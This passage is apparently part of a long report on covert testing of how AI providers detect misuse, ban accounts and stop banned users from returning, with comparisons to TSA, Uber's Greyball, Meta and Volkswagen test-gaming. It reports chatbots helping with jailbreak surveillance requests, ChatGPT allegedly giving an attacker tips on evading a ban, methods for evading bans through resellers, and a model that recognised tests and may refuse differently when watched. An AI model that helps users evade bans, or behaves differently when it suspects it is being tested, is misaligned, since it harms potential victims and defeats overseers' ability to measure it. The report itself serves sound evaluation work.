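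The same gap appeared when the testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and behaved like younger teenagers. OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age from their activity and move them into the teenage version of ChatGPT. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age they gave, but OpenAI did not move the accounts during the test. The result is censored at seven days, because OpenAI might have moved them later. The test also shows that a model can use a fact in conversation while the account system fails to act on it.

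### Alerts within minutes

Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested the alerts across more kinds of risk in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026). They used software to help write prompts in seven categories. Human testers then sent the prompts through ChatGPT's ordinary website from an account registered to a child, while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox.

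Chats about physical harm triggered the most alerts, and chats about pornography and health triggered some. Those about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware triggered none, so a teenager could have asked for scam messages without his parents being told. The alerts probably weren't meant to cover these topics, since OpenAI describes the feature as covering suicide, self-harm and violence. Ersoz and colleagues list deliberate policy as one possible reason for the missing alerts, along with classifier thresholds and undelivered emails.

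In a test session about explosives, ChatGPT showed a warning on screen and the parent received an alert after four minutes. In another about medication, the parent received an alert after 12 minutes although ChatGPT had shown the child no warning, which is direct evidence that ChatGPT can flag a conversation without telling the user.

The reverse also happened: warnings appeared on screen, but the parent received no alert. A covert tester could be wrong to assume that an on-screen warning means the case has reached a reviewer.

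Ersoz and colleagues don't say how many sessions they ran, so their results show that an alert can arrive within minutes but not how often that happens. They also reused a dedicated child account, which built up some history and may have been linked for a long time, so its alerts fit both the Institute's explanation and OpenAI's.

Alerts could become more useful for studying bans. In an update dated 13 July 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says the company will also alert parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. A tester who controlled both accounts would receive a notice with a date and a reason and, unlike the TikTok researchers, would not have to guess the cause of the ban. These alerts would cover only one kind of misuse, and OpenAI may treat teenagers' accounts differently from adults'.

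### A warning after one prompt

An older case involves DALL·E 2, a tool that turns written descriptions into pictures. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) describes Grimm's first use of it in July 2022, the year OpenAI released it. Grimm was an ordinary user who analysed the experience later and had not planned an undercover test.

Grimm's first prompt asked for a crucified pope as painted by Francis Bacon, who was famous for both popes and crucifixions. DALL·E 2 refused within a few seconds, with a warning that the request might break the content policy and that further violations could lead to automatic suspension. It is unclear whether the request was misuse. OpenAI's policy at the time barred any image that wasn't suitable for all ages, including violent and shocking ones, so the warning may have been a correct application of a very broad rule. A fast warning is weaker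 evidence of good misuse detection if people making art receive it too.

Grimm kept the account and relied on Reddit posts for information about bans. The posts suggested that a user who collected tens of warnings in as many minutes was sure to lose access. This is a rare hint about how violations relate to bans on an AI service, but it is second-hand, and users who lose an account after 30 warnings have more reason to post about it than users who keep theirs.

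On DALL·E 2, an automated system checked the prompt, blocked it and threatened suspension in a single step. The user could therefore see that a refusal also counted against the account, but a chatbot may refuse a request without recording anything against the account.

A banned user would have lost access with the email address, payment card and phone number they had used. OpenAI rejected virtual phone numbers, which made a replacement number harder to get. Grimm did not test whether banned users got back in.

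### Prompts without an account

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026), the other academic test, reports how ChatGPT responded to 110 requests for help with surveillance, such as profiling individuals or monitoring activists. The study ran from 2 March to 17 May 2026. Each prompt went to ChatGPT's public website in a new session without logging in.

ChatGPT gave substantive help with 73 of the 110 requests. It helped with 40 of the 55 that used jailbreaks and 33 of the 55 that asked in plain language. Hussain chose the prompts to show the range of possible answers, so these shares don't estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general.

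Logging out made sense because it reproduced what anyone can get for free. It also left OpenAI with no account to warn or ban. OpenAI might still have linked the sessions through the browser or network, but the study does not report any such response.

Testers who count only new accounts will miss banned users who return without logging in. Suppose OpenAI bans Victor, and he opens the website logged out and gets the same kind of scam message from the default model. He has returned within a minute without passing any identity check, though he may face tighter limits or a weaker model. After each ban, testers should repeat the planned request while logged out and report the result separately from the re-entry rate.

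Surveillance is also hard to detect from a single request. A request to design a camera network could come from a stalker, a shopping centre or a secret police force. The difference may be clear only from the user's later requests, which a provider can't easily link if each one arrives in a new anonymous session.

Four responses included a refusal but also gave working code for a narrower, still harmful version of the task. Two automatic graders that researchers often use to score harmful answers rated all four as harmless or nearly harmless. Testers who use software to count refusals could miss cases like these, as could providers that use the same method to decide which accounts to review.

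### Which steps each test observed

None of these tests was designed to measure time to ban or the re-entry rate. The campaigners and Meta's contractors could have added a rough measure with little extra work by checking their accounts for a few more weeks and publishing how many stopped working.

In the table below, "not reported" means that published accounts of the test don't say what happened. It does not mean that nothing did.

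| Test | Model's answers | Sign of detection | Suspension or ban | Return after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and the Center, ten chatbots, 2025 | Eight of ten willing to help | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| The Center, ChatGPT, 2025 | More than half of 1,200 classed as dangerous | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Meta, three rivals, 2025–26 | Logged in spreadsheets | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
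| Youth AI Safety Institute, new accounts, 2026 | Recorded | No alerts | Not reported | Not reported |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, long-used accounts, 2026 | Recorded | Four alerts, up to three days after the first serious message | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ersoz and colleagues, ChatGPT | Recorded | Alerts in three of seven categories, two of them timed at 4 and 12 minutes | Not reported | Not reported |
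| Grimm, DALL·E 2, 2022 | First prompt refused | Immediate warning | Second-hand reports only | Not tested |
| Hussain, ChatGPT, 2026 | 73 of 110 requests answered | Not reported | No account to ban | Not applicable |
| GAO, four chatbots, 2026 | Usable information from all four | Parts of two chat histories deleted, cause unknown | One suspension, after the test | Not tested |

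## What records of real offenders show about bans and returns

Covert tests of AI services have so far led to one known suspension, and the testers did not try to return after it. Real offenders come back after bans, and providers, courts and investigators sometimes disclose what happened to their accounts.

### The Tumbler Ridge accounts

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Most of what is known about the accounts comes from a letter that O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister.

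| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | An automated system flagged the account. After human review, OpenAI banned it but didn't tell the police. |
| Not public | The attacker began using another account. |
| 10 February 2026 | The attack took place. |
| After the attacker's name became public | OpenAI found the other account and gave it to the police. |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI promised to get better at detecting users who return. |

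OpenAI says it didn't see "credible and imminent planning" in June that met its threshold for a police report. About a dozen employees had debated whether to make one, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). Victims' families allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that its global affairs team overruled them, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In both versions, the company noticed the user, read the conversations and closed the account, so a test that only checked for a ban would have counted this case as a success.

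OpenAI already had a system for spotting people who open a new account after a ban for violence, but it missed the attacker's new account. A provider can catch a returning user by linking the new account to the old one or by detecting new violations on it. The linking clearly failed. Whether OpenAI also missed new violations depends on what the attacker wrote and when. In April, neither the contents nor the dates of the later account were public, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) has since described an investigation that found ChatGPT gave the attacker tips on avoiding another ban.

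The return went unnoticed for at most about eight months. A more exact figure may take a while to emerge because OpenAI is fighting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI has also asked a US court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the attack and is trying to keep thousands of the attacker's messages sealed, according to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026).

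A covert test could separate the two kinds of failure. After a ban, some testers would return and send only permitted requests, so the provider could catch them only by linking their new accounts to the banned ones. Others would return and break the rules again.

One of the lawsuits alleges that OpenAI merely deactivated one account rather than banning the attacker, and that the company's help page explained how to register again. If that's right, the attacker may not have had to evade anything. Testers should keep every notice they get after losing an account, since it may show whether the provider meant to exclude the person or only to close the account.

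In the February letter, O'Leary promised stronger detection of attempts to return, priority for the highest-risk offenders and periodic checks of the thresholds at which automated systems flag violence, but set no target or deadline for any of these. O'Leary also wrote that under its revised criteria, OpenAI would report the June account to the police if it found it today. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The most useful figures in it would be how many banned users OpenAI later found on another account and how long that took.

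The case proves that a dangerous person can return after a ban without the provider noticing. It can't show how often this happens, because the public learned of the return only through the killings. If another banned user came back, lost interest and left, nobody outside OpenAI would have a record of it, and OpenAI might not either.

### Networks that replace banned accounts

In the largest disclosed case of returning users, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker AI model on a stronger one's answers. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude: over 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek.

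Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it.

Replacement changes what a ban achieves. In a network of constant size,

accounts running at once = new accounts per day × average life of an account in days

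If accounts last 100 days on average, a network of 20,000 needs 200 new ones a day. If the provider gets ten times faster and bans them after ten days, the network needs 2,000 a day. At the few cents that a phone check costs on many platforms, that might add roughly $200 a day, and the network would be as large as before. Faster bans reduce misuse only when the operator can't find or afford enough replacements. (The lifetimes are invented. Anthropic published neither the average life of these accounts nor the number it banned.)

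Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so each handled more than 3,400 exchanges on average. An account can evidently do a great deal of prohibited work before anybody closes it. But this tells us little about someone like Victor, because a request like Moonshot's to analyse data looks harmless until thousands of similar ones arrive. Anthropic found the pattern by comparing accounts for signs such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing, so a test with ten unconnected accounts would not measure that kind of detection.

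Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic may have been watching the accounts live and leaving them open to learn more, or it may have reconstructed the switch from its logs. If Anthropic was watching live, an outside tester would have seen no sign of the monitoring.

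The figures come from Anthropic, which used them to argue for export controls on chips, so it had some reason to stress the scale. It also had a reason to play the scale down, because it was admitting that one operator kept 20,000 fake accounts open on its service.

### Buying access from a reseller

Individuals can buy resold access too. In *Free tokens for sale* (2026), Okta, which sells login and identity software, found more than half a dozen services advertising on underground forums and messaging apps, some at 70% to 90% below the official price. The sellers pool accounts, many of them opened to collect free trials or credits, and pass each customer's requests through the pool. An exposed status page showed that one service had 881 users, 872 of them active.

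A service's customers may not notice when an AI provider bans one of its accounts. More sophisticated services connect to several models and providers, which limits the disruption, and some offer customer support when an account is closed. Okta also lists sudden loss of service among the drawbacks for buyers, so bans do cause some disruption, but it didn't measure how long the interruptions last.

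Resellers undermine a time penalty for bans. Suppose the ban evaluation finds that a banned person needs eight hours to open a new account. If Victor buys access from a reseller, the reseller does that work instead, spreads the time over hundreds of customers and probably automates most of it, so Victor loses a few minutes at most. His requests may also pass through several accounts alongside other people's, which leaves less of his history for a monitor to examine.

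Other sellers deal in stolen access. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes a batch of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers, including thousands of still-valid login tokens for technology and AI companies. A misuser on a stolen account has a real customer's name, card and history, and Kirk notes that investigators find such a person's activity much harder to trace. When the provider bans the account, the victim loses it and the misuser moves on to another account.

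Okta reports that in April 2026 Anthropic said it would check government identity documents and a live selfie for some new accounts. This should make fake accounts more expensive but could make stolen ones more attractive. Okta recommends passkeys, a login method tied to a device, and has not seen them used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. However, Okta sells products that support passkeys, and it concedes that they won't stop a determined person from opening an account by hand.

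A covert test can't easily measure how banned users return through resold access. A tester who bought it would be paying criminals and might be using a stolen account, so an ethics committee would have good grounds to refuse. If testers only try to sign up again through the provider's own website, their re-entry rate will miss banned users who switch to a reseller. Seized or leaked reseller records are probably the best evidence available on those users.

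### Published counts of bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes its number of bans every six months. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the figure for the previous six months. The series goes back to late 2024, when Anthropic (2025) counted 1.1 million.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
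| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

The number of misusers probably didn't grow eightfold in six months. Anthropic may have gained customers, improved its detection or closed some very large networks, but the count doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic also bans people for reasons unrelated to dangerous requests. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban. Anthropic (2025) mentioned only the usage policy when describing its bans for early 2025. Its description for the following six months added the terms of service and the policy on supported regions, so the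 later counts may cover more kinds of ban. None of the totals separates bans for dangerous requests from bans for using the service in an unsupported country.

Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. It granted about 11% of appeals, up from 3% in the previous half-year. The overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans, but that is not the rate of wrongful bans, because most banned users never appealed. If they had all appealed and won equally often, Anthropic would have overturned 1.2 million bans. That estimate is probably too high, since someone running 20,000 fake accounts has little reason to appeal every ban. The number of wrongful bans could be almost anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million.

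A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the provider was wrong to act. The owner of a stolen account might deserve it back even though somebody did misuse it. Reviewers can also restore accounts that should stay banned. According to a lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI's automated system deactivated a man's account in August 2025 over mass-casualty weapons. The lawsuit says a human reviewer decided the next day that this was a mistake, although the chats named people he was targeting. In a table of appeals, a case like that could look like a wrongful ban that was corrected.

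OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but no total for banned accounts or successful appeals. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on the company's forum, a support representative acknowledged a "known issue" that had wrongly deactivated some accounts.

OpenAI's report under the EU's Digital Services Act counts enforcement actions, but it is hard to work out the number of bans from them. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that warnings appear under "suspension", and that one piece of content can produce several actions. The report also gives the median time, in hours, to act on notices from users and others, which leaves out however long the misuse had gone on before anyone complained. For a broad category, OpenAI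 takes the median of the subcategories' medians, without weighting them by volume. If a thousand notices of one type took a median of one hour and two notices of another type took a median of 99, the category would show 50 hours.

None of these publications gives the time between an account's first violation and its ban. OpenAI hasn't given it for the Tumbler Ridge attacker either, since O'Leary's letter includes the date of the ban but not of the first violation. Providers could calculate this time from their logs for any banned account, but a median of those times would leave out accounts that haven't been caught yet.

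### Why a count of bans is not a detection rate

A provider's detection rate is the share of misusers it detects, but the provider doesn't know how many misusers there are. If it bans 5,000 of 10,000 misusers one year and 20,000 of 100,000 the next, its bans quadruple while its detection rate falls from 50% to 20%.

Better enforcement can even reduce the number of bans. If 1,000 persistent misusers have a re-entry rate of 0.8 and every account they open is eventually banned, they go through an average of five accounts each, for a total of 5,000 bans. If the provider halves the re-entry rate to 0.4, the total drops to about 1,700. A journalist comparing the two reports might wrongly conclude that enforcement had weakened.

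A provider's records can yield a detection rate if someone else has a separate list of offenders. Suppose the police identify 50 scammers from victims' complaints and find that all of them used the same chatbot. They send the names to the provider, which had already flagged 20. Its estimated detection rate for such scammers is then 40%. This works only if the police found the scammers without the provider's help. Even then, the estimate will tend to be too high, because careless criminals are easier for both the police and the provider to catch.

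Nobody has published such a comparison for attack planning, and the known cases are too few to make one. OpenAI had found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's original account before the shooting. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI identified an account linked to the man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University only after that attack. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. The article doesn't mention any action against an account.

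### Comparing records with covert tests

| | Records of real offenders | Covert tests |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Real, and sometimes strong enough to survive many bans | Acted |
| Period covered | Months or years | Hours to weeks so far |
| Who is included | Only offenders whom someone found | Every account the tester opened |
| Violations known | Those in the logs that someone reviewed | All of them |
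| Number of accounts | Up to millions | Usually a handful |

Records can make enforcement look better or worse than it is, depending on who publishes them. Providers mostly write about people they caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "recidivism" by an influence operation that probably came from Russia, which shows that OpenAI can recognise an offender who returns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that the company banned. Courts and newspapers mostly deal with cases that ended badly, and combining their records with the providers' doesn't produce a representative sample.

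Tests avoid this problem because the tester chooses the sample in advance. But a salaried tester has no grievance, no waiting customers and no reason to try a sixth time. Tests could at least copy the long periods seen in real cases without much work. For example, a banned tester could wait three months, then open a new account and use it for an hour a week.

Covert tests and ban records are most useful together, because they allow an estimate of how many offenders a provider missed. Suppose a covert test runs 40 scam accounts for a month and the provider bans ten, or 25%, while correctly banning 5,000 real scam accounts. If it catches real scam accounts at the same rate as test accounts, there were about 20,000 of them, and it missed 15,000. The exact 95% interval for the ban rate is 13% to 41%, so the total could be from about 12,000 to 39,000. If the provider catches real scam accounts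 at half the 25% rate for test accounts, there were 40,000.

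## When the tested organisation recognises the test

If a provider can tell which accounts belong to testers, a covert test may overstate how well the provider catches real misusers. The provider that banned ten of 40 test accounts also banned 5,000 real scam accounts, which at the same rate implied about 20,000 in total. If staff banned six of the ten only because they recognised the testers, the rate for real scammers is closer to 10%, and the total is about 50,000.

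A covert test can fail because staff hear about it in advance (a leak), or because they or their software identify the testers without any warning (recognition). It can also fail because the organisation gets better at whatever the test measures without improving much elsewhere (tuning).

### Warnings at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at US airports. In 2006 the inspector general of its parent department, Homeland Security (DHS), planned covert tests at 14 airports. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) describes how news of the tests leaked.

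On 28 April, while the testers were at the third airport, TSA sent about 388 of its employees an email headed "Notice of possible security test". According to the email, the testers altered the dates on boarding passes, and one tester was a white woman whose identity card showed an Asian woman. A senior official recalled the email within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people received it. Four of them worked at airports that the inspector general had not yet tested.

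TSA denied trying to help anyone cheat. Its head, Hawley (2007), told Congress that the sender of the warning had known nothing about the inspector general's tests and that there was "no intent to tip off". TSA also pointed out that airport police had spread the warning first. The inspector general replied that if staff had really suspected impostors, they would have alerted the FBI or another law enforcement agency, which they had not done.

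A well-meant warning can spoil a test as thoroughly as a malicious one, though intent matters for deciding whom to blame. Failing to report the email was a more avoidable mistake than sending it. Several senior TSA officials, including the liaison to the testing team, knew about it, but none told the inspector general, who could have changed the testers or methods for the remaining 11 airports. The investigation didn't establish whether the warning improved any airport's results.

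There may have been earlier warnings. Clark Ervin, a former DHS inspector general, told Congress that TSA staff had tipped off screeners in San Francisco and Jackson, Mississippi, according to AviationPros' *TSA Chief Promises to Protect Screeners*.

The inspector general still tells each airport's security director about tests in advance to avoid conflicts with airport operations. This advance notice could leak, and a control team at an AI provider would create a similar risk.

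### When screeners know the testers

According to a leaked result recounted in Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*, the inspector general's auditors got weapons and fake explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts in 2015. The auditors had no special training. If the figure is right, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of attempts that screeners stopped is 0.9% to 12%. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) told Congress that the official results are classified. The public summary, read out at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, attributed the results to failures in technology and procedures as well as human error.

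TSA also ran its own covert tests, mostly with local staff. To check the results, it hired a contractor to repeat the same kind of test at 40 airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, so the local results had probably overstated their performance. The size of the gap is classified.

TSA officials suspected that some tests weren't really covert because certain airports had unusually high detection rates. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners didn't know. One small airport used new hires, National Guard members and FBI staff because screeners would have recognised the local TSA employees. Zenko says that testers who feel a professional bond with the screeners may also give themselves away unintentionally.

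Over the next six months, the gap between the contractor's results and the local ones narrowed. TSA attributed this to better communication with the airports' security directors. The local tests may have become more realistic, which would be an improvement, or screeners may have learned to recognise the contractor's testers. An outsider would need to know whether the local scores had fallen or the contractor's had risen to distinguish between these explanations.

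In 2019 GAO found that TSA's inspection office was producing good-quality covert tests but that its security operations office still couldn't ensure the quality of its own results, according to Defense Daily. The inspection office had submitted nine weaknesses for fixing since 2015, but by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them through that process.

### Uber's false app

When Uber started operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without the city's permission, inspectors posed as passengers to collect evidence. Uber identified them by studying its customers. The New York Times' *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (2017) describes Greyball, the tool Uber used against inspectors there and in other cities.

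Uber's staff looked for people who kept opening and closing the app near government offices. They checked whether a payment card was tied to an institution such as a police credit union, and whether a phone was one of the cheap models that officials often bought for undercover work. If they were still unsure, they searched social media. Once they had tagged an official, Uber could show that person a false version of the app, with cars that didn't exist or no cars. If a driver picked up a tagged official by mistake, Uber sometimes called the driver to tell them to end the ride.

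The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials, and refused 29 ride requests in two weeks. One inspector booked four rides in half an hour, and the driver cancelled every time. This could have looked to the inspector like bad luck or a shortage of willing drivers. The tagging became public more than two years later, after four current and former Uber employees spoke to The New York Times and provided documents.

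The bureau also surveyed 60 other agencies. Of the 17 that replied, seven suspected that a ride company had used such software against them, and four said they had evidence. Agencies with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so these figures don't show how common the practice was.

Greyball also had a legitimate use. Uber said the tool protected drivers from people who wanted to harm them and from competitors trying to disrupt the service, and taxi workers in several countries had attacked Uber drivers. But Uber also listed "opponents who collude with officials on secret 'stings'" among Greyball's targets. Fortune (2017) reported that in March 2017 Uber's security chief prohibited using Greyball against local regulators. An AI provider's fraud tools could be misused in the same way, because software that links suspicious accounts can also link testers' accounts.

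### Cleaning up what regulators search for

Japanese regulators tested how well Meta dealt with scams by searching its public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta knew what they would search for, so it could prepare without knowing who was searching. According to Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), which is based on internal documents, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent advertisements. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent.

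According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, staff found fewer than 100 of these advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. Meta then used the tactic in other countries, with lists of keywords meant to mimic regulators' searches.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that this was not misleading. Stone said Meta had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the database, and that fewer scams in the database meant fewer on the platforms. Stone also said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% over the past year.

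The deletions removed real scams, but they can make a platform's improvement look larger than it is. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 fraudulent advertisements and the regulators' searches find 500 of them. If the company deletes only those 500, the regulators see a fall of 100%, while the platform's total falls by 5%. The fall in user reports is better evidence of a general improvement, because cleaning up particular searches wouldn't have much effect on the number of reports, though people can also stop reporting scams for other reasons. Regulators could check for a general improvement by searching for terms that nobody had used before.

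### Volkswagen and the published driving cycle

US regulators measured the exhaust emissions of Volkswagen's cars in a laboratory, on rollers, while each car followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised this pattern and ran the emission controls fully during the test. On the road, it cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The engineers later used the angle of the steering wheel to help the software recognise a test, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

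Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting portable measuring equipment in diesel cars and driving them around California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) gives results for three cars. The two with the highest emissions were Volkswagens, as WVU Today later confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

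| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Car C | Not tested | Within the limit, except on a hilly rural route, where it was about ten times the limit |

The researchers had checked all three cars for faults and found none. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which usually pollute less than cold ones, so the tests were lenient in that respect.

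Even so, the gap didn't prove that anyone had cheated. Car C's emissions also went far over the limit on hills, so a high reading could reflect demanding driving. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested. Regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months, while its employees supplied data meant to suggest innocent mechanical causes. The road tests gave regulators reason to investigate, but they needed evidence about the software to prove deliberate cheating. A later settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment.

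### What could give away a tester of an AI service

An AI provider could recognise testers from how they pay, where they connect from, when they work or what they ask. For example, several accounts might share a payment method or an office network, or start and stop at the same time. Testers might also use prompts from published studies, as GAO's investigators did at first.

Many of these signs also point to fraud, so a provider can ban testers without realising who they are. TikTok may have done this when it banned researchers' accounts that had mostly just watched videos. Such bans are ordinary fraud detection, whereas a provider is gaming the test when it treats an account differently *because* it believes the owner is a tester.

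A provider may ban a tester quickly because it is gaming the test or because the tester looks unusual. If it would ban a real misuser with the same card, network and habits just as quickly, it isn't gaming the test. Even then, the test may overstate how quickly the provider catches misusers who look less unusual.

Harmless control accounts help only partly, because a provider that had recognised the testers and wanted a good score would ban the violating accounts and spare the controls, just as a provider that detected the violations would.

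The model may also recognise a test without anyone at the company intending it to, as GPT-6 Astra often did in one of UK AISI's simulations. If a chatbot refuses more when it suspects a test, a covert tester would overestimate how often it normally refuses.

No published results from covert tests of AI services, including GAO's, show that a provider gamed the test. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tests weren't designed to detect gaming and most recorded little about what happened to the accounts. Reuters' findings about Meta concern its advertising business, not its chatbot.

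Tuning is a more likely problem because a provider can do it with good intentions. After GAO reported a serious failure, a company might reasonably train its classifiers on similar conversations and tell reviewers to prioritise bomb plots and attacks on the power grid. If it takes those reviewers from the fraud team, it may do better on GAO's next test but take longer to ban Victor.

### Making a test harder to recognise

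Testers from several organisations, with different backgrounds and ways of working, are harder to recognise as a group than one team in one office. They also limit the damage from a leak, since the provider can't identify the rest from a description of one tester. But they cost more to recruit and train, and every additional person could reveal the test. They may break the rules in slightly different ways, which makes their results harder to compare.

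**Random timing.** If a provider learns that a test will fall in a particular fortnight, it can bring in extra reviewers for those two weeks. If the test accounts start on random dates over a year, it would have to keep the extra reviewers all year, and Victor would face them too. But the provider will probably change its models and safeguards several times during the year, so the accounts won't all test the same system.

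Testers can withhold their prompts and account details until the test is over, and keep some prompts secret for the next round. Volkswagen's software could recognise the laboratory emissions test partly because the driving pattern was public. However, outsiders can't check a secret method, and a provider can reasonably object to criticism based on conversations it hasn't seen. A tester who finds a dangerous weakness may also have to report it immediately, even though this will reveal the test.

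Testers also need to replace material that has become familiar. The TSA shows screeners images of prohibited items on their X-ray machines and may retire an image once most screeners spot it. But if a tester changes everything every year, nobody can tell whether the provider has improved.

A compromise is to write 40 scenarios, use a random 20 in the first year and publish them, then run all 40 in the second year. Suppose the provider bans 30% of accounts in the first year. In the second, it bans 70% of those using the published scenarios and 35% of those using the unpublished ones. Because the published scenarios were picked at random, they shouldn't be systematically easier, so most of the apparent improvement would be specific to them. The tester has to write twice as many scenarios, and the 20 unpublished ones will be new to the provider only the first time they are used.

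The easiest precaution is to require anyone who learns of a leak to tell the tester at once. The tester can then change the remaining accounts, or at least report the results from before and after the leak separately.

### Comparing announced with unannounced tests

Testers can check more directly whether recognition matters by randomly assigning accounts to two groups, running the same test on both, and telling the provider about only one. They ask the provider to enforce its rules as usual, because the comparison is useless if the announced accounts are exempt from bans.

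Suppose the provider bans 40 of 50 announced accounts within two weeks and 20 of 50 unannounced ones. The gap is 40 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 22 to 58. With only ten accounts in each group, eight bans and four bans would give the same gap, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

The two groups should ideally run over the same period. TSA's contractor tested airports after the local staff had, so some of the difference could have come from changes between the two rounds of tests. But if the groups run together, the announced test may make reviewers more alert to every account, which would raise the ban rate in the unannounced group and hide part of the gap.

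| Result | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider bans more announced accounts | Announced tests overstate its usual performance | Chance, or an unannounced group that differs in some other way |
| The provider bans about the same share of both | Announcing the test makes little difference | The provider recognised the unannounced accounts too, or the test was too small |
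| The provider bans more unannounced accounts | Its fraud checks react to something about those accounts | Reviewers are lenient with accounts they know are tests |

Even a large, reliable gap in favour of announced accounts wouldn't prove gaming. Reviewers may try harder when they know someone is checking, or managers may assign their best people to the case. The gap would still matter because Victor doesn't announce himself, so the results of sanctioned red-teaming would be a poor guide to how the provider treats him.

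The absence of a gap is also ambiguous. To find out whether ride companies had kept evading inspections after April 2015, the Portland Bureau of Transportation compared drivers whom inspectors had hailed through an app with drivers they had approached at the airport. A company that recognised an inspector in its app could send its best driver, but it couldn't choose who was checked at the airport. The two groups failed inspections at similar rates and were similar in age and experience. The bureau found no evidence of evasion, but warned that this didn't prove there had been none.

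To establish that a provider gamed the test, investigators would need evidence from inside the provider, such as staff messages or a rule that singles out accounts thought to belong to testers. Review times could provide a clue. If reviewers read flags on the test accounts within an hour while equally serious flags on other accounts wait four days, someone has probably recognised the testers, unless the test accounts share some other feature that moves them up the queue. The dated record that the provider hands over before it sees the list of test accounts should therefore include review times for all flagged accounts.

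## Terms of service, criminal law and permission to test

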